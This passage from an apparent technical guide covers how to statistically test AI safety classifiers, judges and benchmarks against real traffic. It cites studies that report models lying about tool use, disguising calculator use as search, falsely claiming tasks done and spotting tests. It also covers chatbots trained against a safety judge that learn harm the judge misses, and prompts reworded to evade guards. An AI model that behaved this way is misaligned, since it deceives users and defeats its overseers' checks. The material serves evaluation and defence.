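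The company can name one primary test in advance, such as the trend test across all five tiers, and run it at the full 5 percent level. It can then run further tests in a preset order, each at 5 percent, as long as it stops at the first nonsignificant result. But the overall trend can be strong even when the classifier ranks risk poorly in one language, and a badly chosen order can end the testing before it reaches the most important test.

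To preregister the analysis, the company writes down its tiers, definition of harm, thresholds, exclusions and tests in advance, and stores the document where nobody can change it unnoticed. A reader can then count the tests and see which ones are missing from the report. The company still needs to correct for multiple comparisons, because planning 48 tests does not reduce the number of false findings they produce. Preregistration also takes time and does not stop someone from looking at the data first. The most worrying failure may be one that nobody planned to look for. The company should still report such a failure, say that it was unplanned, and test it on new labels.

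**Partial pooling** uses a hierarchical model to pull each group's harm rate towards the average, most strongly for groups with few cases. The company could also use this model for clusters. In an invented example, the average rate in tier 5 is 22 percent, and the variation between languages gives that average the same weight as 20 conversations. If a language has 6 harmful conversations out of 10, its estimate falls from 60 percent to (6 + 4.4) / 30, or 35 percent. With 60 out of 100, it falls only to 54 percent. Extreme results from small groups no longer dominate the list, and the company doesn't need a cut-off. However, if the first language really has a rate of 60 percent, the lower estimate hides much of the problem, and a classifier is likely to have had the least training data in languages with few conversations.

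### Ten guards on 1,445 prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), Young gave ten guard models the same 1,445 prompts and compared their decisions with McNemar's test. Ten models make 45 pairs, so Young used a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.05 / 45, or about 0.0011. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy, at 85.3 percent, followed by WildGuard at 82.8 and Granite Guardian 3.3 at 81.0. The lowest was 38.0 percent.

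The method suits the question, but the paper describes results only for the nine pairs that include Qwen3Guard. It reports p-values below 0.001 for all nine but doesn't give the number of disagreements. Qwen3Guard leads WildGuard by about 36 prompts. McNemar's z is that lead divided by the square root of the number of prompts that only one of the two guards got right. For a p-value below 0.001, there can be at most about 120 such prompts. Qwen3Guard made about 212 mistakes, so WildGuard must have made at least 170 of the same ones. That is possible, since guards often fail on the same difficult prompts. If their mistakes were independent, the p-value would be about 0.07.

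The correction also doesn't cover the paper's main finding, that guards are much less accurate on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 from public sources. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0 to 33.8 percent, which would remain significant after any correction. A figure labels the drop as significant for all ten guards. But Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent, which gives a z of about 1.5 (p = 0.14). The smallest Llama Guard fell by 9.9 points (p of about 0.02), which would not remain significant after correcting for the nine guards in the paper's table of drops.

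The difference in the share of harmless prompts is a more serious problem than the number of tests. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, against roughly 500 of the 1,300 public ones. (The exact figure is uncertain because the listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445.) Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3 percent of harmless prompts and caught 21.8 percent of harmful ones. If those two rates stayed the same, its accuracy would be about 51 percent on the public mix and 27 percent on the new one, which accounts for 24 of the 26 points it lost. For Qwen3Guard, the change in mix explains only about 3 of the 57 points lost, so its failure on the new prompts is real. However, Young wrote those prompts to get past guards, and they may not resemble what a company's users send.

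## Testing rankings of models, harm categories and benchmarks

Besides conversations, a company may want to rank the chatbot models it could use or the types of harm it should expect. It often relies on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts on which each model gets a score, but it is often unclear whether a benchmark's ranking holds in real use. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers and found a gap between how useful benchmarks are meant to be for evaluating deployed systems and how useful they are in practice.

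The invented sample had 1,000 conversations to rank, but a comparison of models may have only five models. Sampling more conversations from each model makes the estimate of its harm rate more precise but doesn't increase the number of models being ranked.

### Spearman's and Kendall's correlations

Spearman's correlation, ρ, measures how far each unit moves between two rankings. If d is the difference between a unit's two ranks and n is the number of units, then, without ties,

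ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n × (n² − 1))

Kendall's correlation, τ, counts pairs. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n × (n − 1) / 2)

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are both 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. In the invented data, ordering the five tiers by harm rate instead of by score swaps tiers 3 and 4. Each of these tiers moves one place, so the sum of squared rank differences, Σ d², is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12 / 120 = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs of tiers keep their order and one reverses, so τ is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

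Kendall's τ is easier to interpret than Spearman's ρ. It equals twice the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus 1 (*Signal and Noise*, 2025), just as Somers' D equals twice the AUROC, minus 1. One large move lowers Spearman's ρ more than several small moves with the same total, because ρ squares the differences in rank.

### How little five models can show

Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. A benchmark unrelated to harm in use would still match the ranking by observed harm perfectly one time in 120 by chance, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/120, or 0.008. With four models it is 1/24, or 0.04. A company that tested five models separately in each of seven harm categories could not get a significant result in any of them after a Bonferroni correction, because the cut-off would be 0.05/7, or 0.007.

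This kind of test discards a lot of information, as the invented tiers show. Five of the 120 possible orders of the tiers give a ρ of at least 0.9, so the one-sided p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04. The trend test on the same data gave a p-value of about 3 in 10¹² because it used all 1,000 conversations. The trend test is the right choice for a question about these five tiers. But if the question is whether a benchmark predicts harm for models in general, the models are the sample, and a test that counts conversations would overstate the evidence.

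Chance can also produce strong correlations between small rankings. For two unrelated rankings of n models, ρ has a standard deviation of 1 / √(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe records of agent behaviour from unsafe ones, and AgentHarm tests whether the model will carry out harmful tasks itself. Across seven models, the share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of −0.64 with its safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. The correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. About a quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

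Even 18 models is a small sample. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave correlations ranging from −0.22 to +0.39. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other, so they are not fully independent data points.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found little agreement among four agent benchmarks' rankings of 12 models. The benchmarks test different things, such as refusing a harmful request or ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that any of them is wrong, but a company can't substitute one for another.

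Before attributing low agreement to a flaw in the benchmark, the company should check how consistently the benchmark ranks the same models. *BenchBrowser* (2026) ranks models on a full set of questions and again on random subsets. If the two rankings have an average τ of 0.8, a different benchmark of the same size is unlikely to do better. The judge is another source of noise. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 versions of a judge's instructions. The average τ between versions was 0.89, so two versions typically ordered about one of the 15 pairs of models differently. Only the four models between the safest and the least safe changed places.

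### Forecasting harm by replaying conversations

OpenAI has tested its rankings against real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that the company published in June 2026:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
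3. Use a judge to label each reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The share of replies with each behaviour is the forecast.
4. After the release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 behaviours they studied, eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were forms of misalignment, such as lying about tool use, or signs that the model was treating the conversation as a test.

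They compared the method with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The comparison covered nine content categories across three changes of model, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of those 13 cases, while the difficult prompts got it right in 7.

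That lead is not conclusive, because it rests on five cases in which only the simulation was right. There were no cases in which only the difficult prompts were right, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06. Three of the five cases were about extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any difficult prompt. The difficult prompts therefore predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, and nobody knows before a release which changes will be large.

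OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, over 60 combinations of behaviour and release. This is a Pearson correlation between the logarithms of the rates, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for a rare behaviour as for a common one. It doesn't show that the forecasts were the right size, because it would still be 0.91 if every forecast were a fifth of its current value. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

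The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Any remaining gap from the real rate had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools behave. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

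The same judge, based on GPT-5, labelled both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses a type of harm in both, the forecast will still look accurate. The comparison therefore tests whether the simulation predicts the judge's labels, which may differ from the labels people would give.

### Scoring forecasts of rare behaviour

Williams and colleagues preregistered their main tests and scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If K of N replies show the behaviour and the forecast rate is p, the score is

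−(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

Lower scores are better. For calculator hacking, a perfect forecast of 35.2 per 100,000 would score 315 after multiplying the score by 100,000. On the same scale, using the previous model's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 as the forecast scored about 332, and the simulation's forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 scored about 388.

A forecast of exactly zero would get an infinitely bad score if the behaviour occurred even once. The researchers avoided this with Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K / N with (K + ½) / (N + 1). With no cases in 200,000 replies, the forecast becomes 0.25 per 100,000.

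They compared the simulation with rates estimated from the difficult prompts using data from earlier models, and with the previous model's real rates. For each behaviour, they subtracted the alternative's score from the simulation's. A sign-flip test then checked whether the average difference could be due to chance. If two methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Nine behaviours have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of signs. In the final comparison with the difficult prompts, 24 of the 512 gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average, so the p-value was 24 / 512, or 0.047.

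The results changed during the study.

| Stage of the analysis | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts from an improved simulation, before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After final corrections, made with the outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation had a better average score than the previous model's rates only at the second stage, and that lead was not statistically significant. Its advantage over the difficult-prompt forecasts is suggestive, but Williams and colleagues say the final result should not count as confirmation because they made the last two corrections after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made their own method compare less favorably. One fixed an error that had weakened the difficult-prompt forecasts, and the other replaced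 a mistyped previous rate of 74 per 100,000 for fabricated facts with the correct 267.7.

Three behaviours largely determined the comparison with previous rates. The simulation did much better than the previous rate for lying about tools, forecasting 198 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 207 and the previous rate was 65. It did much worse for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Extremism became about five times as common but hardly affected the average because it was still rare. The score gives common behaviours the most weight, so a company worried about rare, severe harm should also look at each category separately.

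### Why a stable ranking needs a baseline

Suppose a company wants to know which types of disallowed content will be most common after a release. The table gives the published rates for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies, with ranks in brackets. The ranks and the correlations based on them were calculated for this reference.

| Category | Real rate | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
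| Sexual content | 110.2 (1) | 92.1 (1) | 88.7 (1) |
| Harassment | 63.4 (2) | 36.5 (2) | 56.0 (2) |
| Hate | 39.0 (3) | 25.1 (3) | 17.9 (4) |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 (4) | 10.6 (7) | 12.6 (6) |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 (5) | 15.9 (4) | 25.0 (3) |
| Violence | 13.7 (6) | 11.5 (6) | 11.4 (7) |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 (7) | 7.9 (8) | 7.2 (8) |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 (8) | 12.0 (5) | 13.3 (5) |
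| Mental health | 5.2 (9) | 3.1 (10) | 3.5 (10) |
| Extremism | 4.6 (10) | 1.3 (11) | 0.9 (11) |
| Self-harm | 3.7 (11) | 5.5 (9) | 5.1 (9) |

For the forecast, the squared differences in rank add up to 26, so ρ is 1 − 156 / 1,320, or 0.88. Chance would produce a correlation this high less than once in a thousand times. But the previous model's rates have the same sum of squared differences, so their ρ is the same. Kendall's τ is 0.75 for both, so copying the old rates would have ranked the categories as well as running the simulation did.

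The order of the categories depends heavily on what people ask chatbots for, which changes slowly. Sexual content was the most common category for both models, and any forecast that reflects this will get a high correlation. The p-value only rules out a random ranking, which nobody would have used as a forecast. The same problem affects the correlation of 0.91. Across all 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, the correlation between logarithms is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous rates (again this reference's calculation).

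A fairer test of the simulation is whether it predicts changes. For nine of the content categories, Williams and colleagues also published simulated rates for the previous model. The ranking of these categories by how much the simulated rate rose or fell correlates with their ranking by how much the real rate did, with a ρ of about 0.88. The previous model's rates can't predict this order, because using them as a forecast assumes that nothing changes. One weakness of this calculation is that the simulated and real rates for the previous model come from the same period of traffic and may share some chance variation. But the result fits the researchers' view that the simulation has a fairly constant bias, which would largely cancel out when one simulated rate is divided by another.

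A company could therefore try multiplying the previous model's real rate by the simulated change. For hate, this gives a forecast of 31 per 100,000, which is closer to the real rate of 39 than the original forecast of 25. Because the idea came from these data, the company would need a new release to test it properly.

Benchmark scores need baselines too. R-Judge's main score is F1, and Wang, Han and colleagues calculated that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

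### Can public conversations stand in for private ones?

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute, the public data set that *WildChat* (2024) introduced. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, by users who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared each model's rates of bad behaviour with those in its real traffic.

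For each of 18 categories, one test compared a ranking of the five models by their rates on WildChat with a ranking by their real rates. The average rank correlation (ρ) was 0.57. Ranking models within each category is a good choice because consistent differences between categories can't inflate the correlation.

One category would show little, since unrelated rankings of five models have a ρ of 0.6 or more 17.5 percent of the time. Averaging over 18 categories makes chance a much less likely explanation, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00002. But the same five models appear in every category, so if one model behaves badly in most of them, a chance match on that model's rank is counted many times. A stricter test would shuffle the models' names in the same way in every category. Its p-value could not be below 1/120, because five models can be ordered in only 120 ways.

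Williams and colleagues report a similar but weaker result for three of the models. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models had the lower rate 63.9 percent of the time, equivalent to a τ of about 0.28. Replaying recent private traffic also gave more accurate rates, with an average error of 1.75-fold, compared with 2.44-fold for WildChat.

WildChat did worst on six categories of agent behaviour, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This isn't surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and hardly any involve tools. The data set is more useful for comparing models as chatbots than as agents.

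The researchers then compared models from different companies. They collected each model's replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 models, they could compare the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The two rankings had a ρ of 0.97 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

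Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the close agreement between the tests and say they don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also predicts serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failings, such as making things up or complying too readily, so that both tests measure general quality. If the second explanation is right, the agreement provides little evidence about serious misbehaviour.

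Release dates could also explain much of this agreement. The researchers found a similar trend over time in both tests. If newer models generally do better on both, sorting the models by date might reproduce either ranking fairly well. Sheahan and Carroll don't report this baseline. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a harder test.

The judge may also favour models from its own company. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 as the judge reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs of models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared preference for OpenAI's models.

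### Weighting benchmark failures by how often people ask

Benchmarks usually test each type of harm with a set number of prompts, however often people ask for it in practice. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a simple adjustment:

weighted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Yu and colleagues took refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark. They took prevalence, the share of real requests that fall into the category, from WildChat. The table shows the result for DBRX Instruct, an older model that refused few requests.

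| Category | Requests not refused | Prevalence | Weighted frequency per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 83.9% | 0.79% | 663 |
| Self-harm | 72.2% | 0.05% | 36 |
| Sexual content | 61.5% | 5.93% | 3,647 |
| Hate | 59.3% | 0.14% | 83 |

Sexual content moves from third place to first, and self-harm from second to last. The weighting doesn't always change the order. Claude 3 Haiku already had the most failures on sexual content, followed by violence, hate and self-harm, and the weighted order is the same. But sexual content goes from 1.3 times the figure for violence to nearly 10 times. (These figures come from the paper's appendix, because its main text swaps the two categories.)

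Yu and colleagues say that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but not necessarily for a total across categories. Claude 3 Opus refused 85 percent of requests on average over the four categories, and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 83 percent. By this reference's calculation, their weighted frequencies add up to about 2,000 per 100,000 for Opus and 1,370 for Llama. The order reverses because Llama refused more of the sexual requests, which dominate the total. A company that considers advice on self-harm much worse than an erotic story would also need to weight the categories by severity.

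### How far to trust the prevalence figures

The prevalence estimates are rough because they depend on who contributed conversations and on an automatic filter. In WildChat, sexual content made up 88.5 percent of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that the same tool flagged 6.05 percent of user messages in WildChat, 3.08 percent in the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection, and 2.9 percent in ShareChat's own data. The rate in a company's traffic could differ from all three.

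Errors in WildChat's prevalence figures are more likely to change the ranking where the gaps between categories are small. For DBRX Instruct, the weighted figure for sexual content is 5.5 times the figure for violence, so sexual content would still rank first even if WildChat overstated its prevalence twofold. The figure for hate is only 2.3 times the figure for self-harm, so moderate errors in both could reverse their order. OpenAI's real rates for GPT-5.4 also put sexual content first and self-harm last, which partly supports the top and bottom of the ranking.

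Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's. Real requests may be milder, and the filter may flag some that the model has good reason to answer. The weighted figure leaves out any filters around the model. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5's real rates of unsafe replies to be lower than its estimates for typical traffic, because its other safeguards would stop some unsafe replies.

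Also weighting by the number of users can reverse a ranking of models. Yu and colleagues estimated the monthly harm from poor answers to American teenagers who had injured themselves in a suicide attempt. Their estimate for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times that for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, mostly because they assumed it had about 20 times as many conversations. Per conversation, the estimated harm from claude-sonnet-5 was about 1.5 times that from gpt-5.6-sol. A regulator deciding which model to examine first might use the total, while a company choosing a model needs the rate per conversation.

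## Checking that the result holds in use

The invented company's 1,000 labels come from one period of traffic. Later, harm may become more or less common, people may start having new kinds of conversations, or the company may change its policy on what counts as harmful. Each of these changes would worsen the classifier's performance in a different way.

### Three kinds of change

Label shift is a change in the base rate of harmful conversations, while harmful and harmless conversations each look the same as before. Covariate shift is a change in the kinds of conversations people have, while any given conversation stays as harmful as it was. Concept shift is a change in which conversations count as harmful.

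The next table shows the invented sample after one change of each kind. First, the base rate doubles to 8 percent. Next, a new coding product adds 500 conversations, 20 of them harmful, and the classifier puts them all in tier 1. Last, a stricter policy changes 12 tier 1 conversations from harmless to harmful. The final column gives the observed number of harmful conversations divided by the number predicted from the scores after Platt scaling.

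| Change (invented data) | AUROC | Recall at 0.60 | Precision at 0.60 | Observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 45% | 12% | 1.0 |
| Base rate doubles | 0.77 | 45% | 22% | 1.9 |
| New coding product | 0.66 | 30% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Stricter policy | 0.64 | 35% | 12% | 1.3 |

If only the base rate changes, the ranking stays the same but the scores are no longer calibrated. The harm rate rises from 22 to 37 percent in tier 5, from 8 to 15 percent in tier 3 and from 7 to 14 percent in tier 4. A company that accepts nine false alarms for each harmful conversation should now flag all three tiers, because their harm rates are above 10 percent. The old repaired scores for tiers 3 and 4 are still below 10 percent, so the company would flag only tier 5 and miss 38 of the 80 harmful conversations.

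If the company knows the new base rate, it can correct the scores with Bayes' rule. If it doesn't, it can estimate the rate from unlabelled traffic by adjusting the scores to a guessed rate, using the average adjusted score as the next guess, and repeating until the guess stops changing. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested this method on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option it is given. On a hate speech data set, Jev's expected calibration error was about 28 percent before any shift. Under shift, the method lowered the error by only 1.8 percentage points, while recalibrating on labelled data lowered it much further.

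The new product and the stricter policy can each damage ranking, calibration and decisions at the threshold at once. In both invented cases, tier 1 ends up with a higher harm rate than tier 2. The cases look much alike in the table but need different responses. To tell them apart, the company can have reviewers relabel some old conversations under the current policy. Many labels will change if the policy is the cause, but few will if the product is.

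Monitoring unlabelled traffic would miss some of these changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which develops a label-free test for harmful shifts, lists concept shift as undetectable without labels. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic comments, notes that coded language or abuse of one group can increase while the overall mix of text changes only modestly.

### Testing on data sets left out of training

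A company can look for some of these problems before release with leave-one-dataset-out testing. Researchers train the classifier on all but one of their data sets, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each data set in turn. In ordinary cross-validation, they pool the data and split it at random, training on most of it and testing on the rest, so the test cases come from the same sources as the training cases.

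Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared cross-validation with testing on left-out data sets, using 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets and simple classifiers that take a language model's internal signals as input. With signals from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out data sets. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognise data sets instead of attacks. Many of the data sets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognises the format of a company's emails, for example, can label them all harmless. A separate classifier identified a prompt's data set 96.6 percent of the time. Accuracy also fell on data sets that contain both kinds of prompt, so the problem was not limited to the one-sided ones.

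Part of the fall in AUROC may come from pooling the results. A different classifier scores each left-out data set, and if some of these classifiers give higher scores overall, the pooled AUROC falls even when each one ranks its own data set well. However, a data set with only one kind of prompt has no AUROC of its own, so some pooling is hard to avoid.

Removing a data set from the results is a much weaker test than removing it from training. Hu dropped each of seven benchmarks in turn from the comparison of moderators, and the moderators' order by F1 did not change. No single benchmark therefore determined the order, but the moderators might still do worse on new kinds of content.

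The invented company could test its repairs in the same way, by fitting Platt scaling on every language but one, checking the scores in the language left out, and repeating this for each language.

### CorrectGuard: ranking a guard's decisions

Privacy rules can prevent a company from reading any of its users' conversations. In *CorrectGuard* (October 2026), Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman tried to estimate how well a guard works in that situation. They trained separate models on labelled public data to predict whether a guard's decision was correct, then tested them on data sets left out of training.

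The study used 13 data sets and three guards, whose average accuracies were 0.58 (Granite Guardian 3.1 2B), 0.68 (Qwen3Guard 8B) and 0.69 (GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B). Five of the correctness models gave probabilities, giving 15 pairings of guard and model. For each pairing, the researchers sorted the guard's decisions into five equal bins by predicted correctness. Accuracy was higher in the top bin than in the bottom one in all 15 pairings, and it rose from each bin to the next in 9 of them. In the best pairing, the top bin's accuracy was about 37 percentage points above the bottom bin's.

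The ranking held up better than the calibration. AUROC ranged from 0.554, barely better than chance, to 0.781. The lowest ECE was 0.206, so even the best-calibrated probabilities were typically about 20 points off. Calibration probably did worse because a guard's accuracy varies greatly between data sets. This upsets calibration in the same way as a change in the base rate, but it does not affect an AUROC calculated within each data set.

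These scores rank the guard's decisions by how likely they are to be correct, not cases by harm. As with confidence in a label, the top bin can include both harmless conversations that the guard passed and harmful ones that it flagged, while the bottom bin mixes missed harms with false alarms. The five-bin result therefore supports sending doubtful decisions to a stronger reviewer, but it is not evidence that a guard's risk tiers track harm rates.

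### How acting on a score changes the evidence

Once the company acts on the scores, it changes the data it will use to test them. If it blocks tier 5 in the invented sample and labels only the remaining conversations, the measured base rate falls from 4 to 3.1 percent and AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.72. The classifier hasn't changed, but the data no longer include the harmful conversations it ranked highest. The company therefore needs labelled answers to some blocked prompts.

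Users also adapt to the classifier. Suppose the users behind 6 of the 11 harmful conversations in tier 5 reword their requests until the classifier puts them in tier 1. In this invented case, tier 5's harm rate falls from 22 to 11 percent, tier 1's rises from 1 to 2.5 percent, and AUROC drops to 0.66. The requests that succeed may also be the ones that score lowest, as in Luo and colleagues' test of altered requests.

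A company may use the classifier to train its chatbot through reinforcement learning. The chatbot produces answers, the classifier scores them, and training makes the answers rated safer more likely. If the classifier overlooks some kinds of harm, training won't penalize them and may even encourage them.

### When a safety judge becomes the reward

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, November 2026) measured where harmful answers end up during such training. The researchers trained two chatbots, from the Llama and Qwen families, mostly with Jev as the judge. Jev gives each answer a probability of being harmful, and the researchers treated a verdict as confident if its probability was at least 0.93. A confidence gate accepts confident verdicts and can send the rest to a stronger judge, so a harmful answer that Jev confidently calls safe gets through unchecked.

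Other judges, which played no part in the reward, decided which answers were harmful. The study tracks two numbers, the share of harmful answers that the gate passes and the amount of passed harm among all answers to harmful prompts:

amount passed = share of answers that are harmful × share of harmful answers passed

If the share passed rises while the amount falls, there is less harm overall, but more of what remains is the kind the judge misses. If the amount rises, harm is shifting toward the kind the judge misses. The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 in three of the Llama runs. The researchers used Qwen3Guard to identify harm in the first two rows and gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, in the third.

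| Reward | Answers that are harmful | Harmful answers passed | Amount passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| WildGuard's probability | about 10% → 3% | 9.7% → 66.0% | 0.95% → 2.01% |

When the reward was Jev's probability, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, while the share passed usually rose, a pattern called concentration. When the reward was the same judge's verdict rounded to 0 or 1, the amount of passed harm rose significantly in both runs, which is called escape. Testing only on a public benchmark would have missed this increase, because the success rate of attacks on the chatbot in HarmBench fell from 28.7 percent to about 16 percent in both of those runs.

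The result for WildGuard depends on which model judges the harm. With gpt-oss as the judge, the amount of harm passed rose in both runs, significantly in one, but with Qwen3Guard it barely changed. Most of the answers behind the rise began with a refusal and then gave the requested content anyway. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using two reference judges.

Human annotators found much less harm than the reference judges did. The final human label was "harmful" for 13.3 percent of the 60 answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, and the two annotators often disagreed. The audit covered only the last 50 steps of two runs, so it can't confirm whether harm among passed answers rose or fell. It did show that the judges miss many of the same harmful answers. The annotators labelled 10 confidently passed answers as harmful, and the best of the other judges flagged one of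 them.

Training a chatbot with a guard can leave mostly the harmful answers that the guard misses. The guard's recall, the share of harmful answers it catches, can therefore be lower on the trained chatbot even though fewer harmful answers get through. A company testing its risk tiers should report both recall and how many harmful answers get through, or it may retire a guard that has helped reduce them.

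### A monitoring routine

The invented company could repeat these steps every month:

1. Draw 200 conversations at random from every tier, including the lowest tier and any tier it blocks. Take at most one conversation per user and record each conversation's chance of selection.
2. Mix in 100 conversations from the original test, and have reviewers label them all under the current policy without seeing scores or old labels.
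3. Run the trend test and calculate a weighted AUROC with its interval, for all traffic and for each main language and product.
4. Compare the observed number of harmful conversations with the predicted number, and estimate the calibration slope.
5. Apply rules that the company wrote down before the first month.

Companies already do some of this checking. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system that accepts confident automatic labels and sends uncertain cases to people. The system also samples the accepted labels for quality checks at the same rate as human labels.

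With 200 labels per tier each month, the company would usually detect a rise in tier 5 from 22 to 37 percent within a month. Collecting the 2,300 labels needed to tell 1 percent from 2 percent in tier 1 would take nearly a year, so the company has to combine several months of labels before it can say much about the lowest tier.

The two calibration checks in step 4 call for different responses. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates them in a study of models that predict which borrowers will repay a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, more people repay early, but the model may still correctly rank who is most likely to. Xu's method takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only whether the higher-scored loans were the ones repaid.

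The same reasoning works for conversations. Suppose exactly one of two conversations is harmful, and their scores are 0.90 and 0.10. The odds of the first score are 81 times those of the second. If the calibration slope is 1, the odds that the first conversation is the harmful one are 81 to 1. With the invented classifier's slope of 0.54, they are 81^0.54, or about 11 to 1. The base rate cancels out in both calculations because it affects both conversations equally.

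AUROC is less useful for this purpose because it varies from month to month even when the slope is constant. Xu simulated early repayments with a fixed slope and reproduced 78 percent of the monthly variation in AUROC from 2004 to 2015 and 70 percent in later data. Both estimates are imprecise. A company that retired its classifier after one month of low AUROC would often be reacting to noise or to a change in the mix of cases.

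The company's rules could look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The total is wrong, but the slope and trend are steady | Adjust the intercept |
| The slope has changed, but the trend is still clear | Refit Platt scaling and check it on the next month's labels |
| Old conversations get different labels | Find out whether the policy or the reviewers changed, then repeat the full test |
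| The supplier changes the classifier or judge | Rescore stored cases before using the new version |
| The ranking fails in one language or product | Stop using the score there |
| The ranking fails across all traffic | Retire the score |

Rescoring can be very cheap. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 stored items for 14 cents. The old and new verdicts agreed on at least 98 percent of the items in each data set. Confident misses on the main data set went from 30 to 29, so the weakness remained after the update.

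The definition of "fails" has to allow for small samples. The company might decide that a score with an AUROC below 0.65 is not worth its reviewers' time, and retire the score if the whole 95 percent interval for its AUROC is below 0.65. If it uses the score to block people without review, it could apply a stricter rule and keep the score only while the whole interval is above 0.65.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

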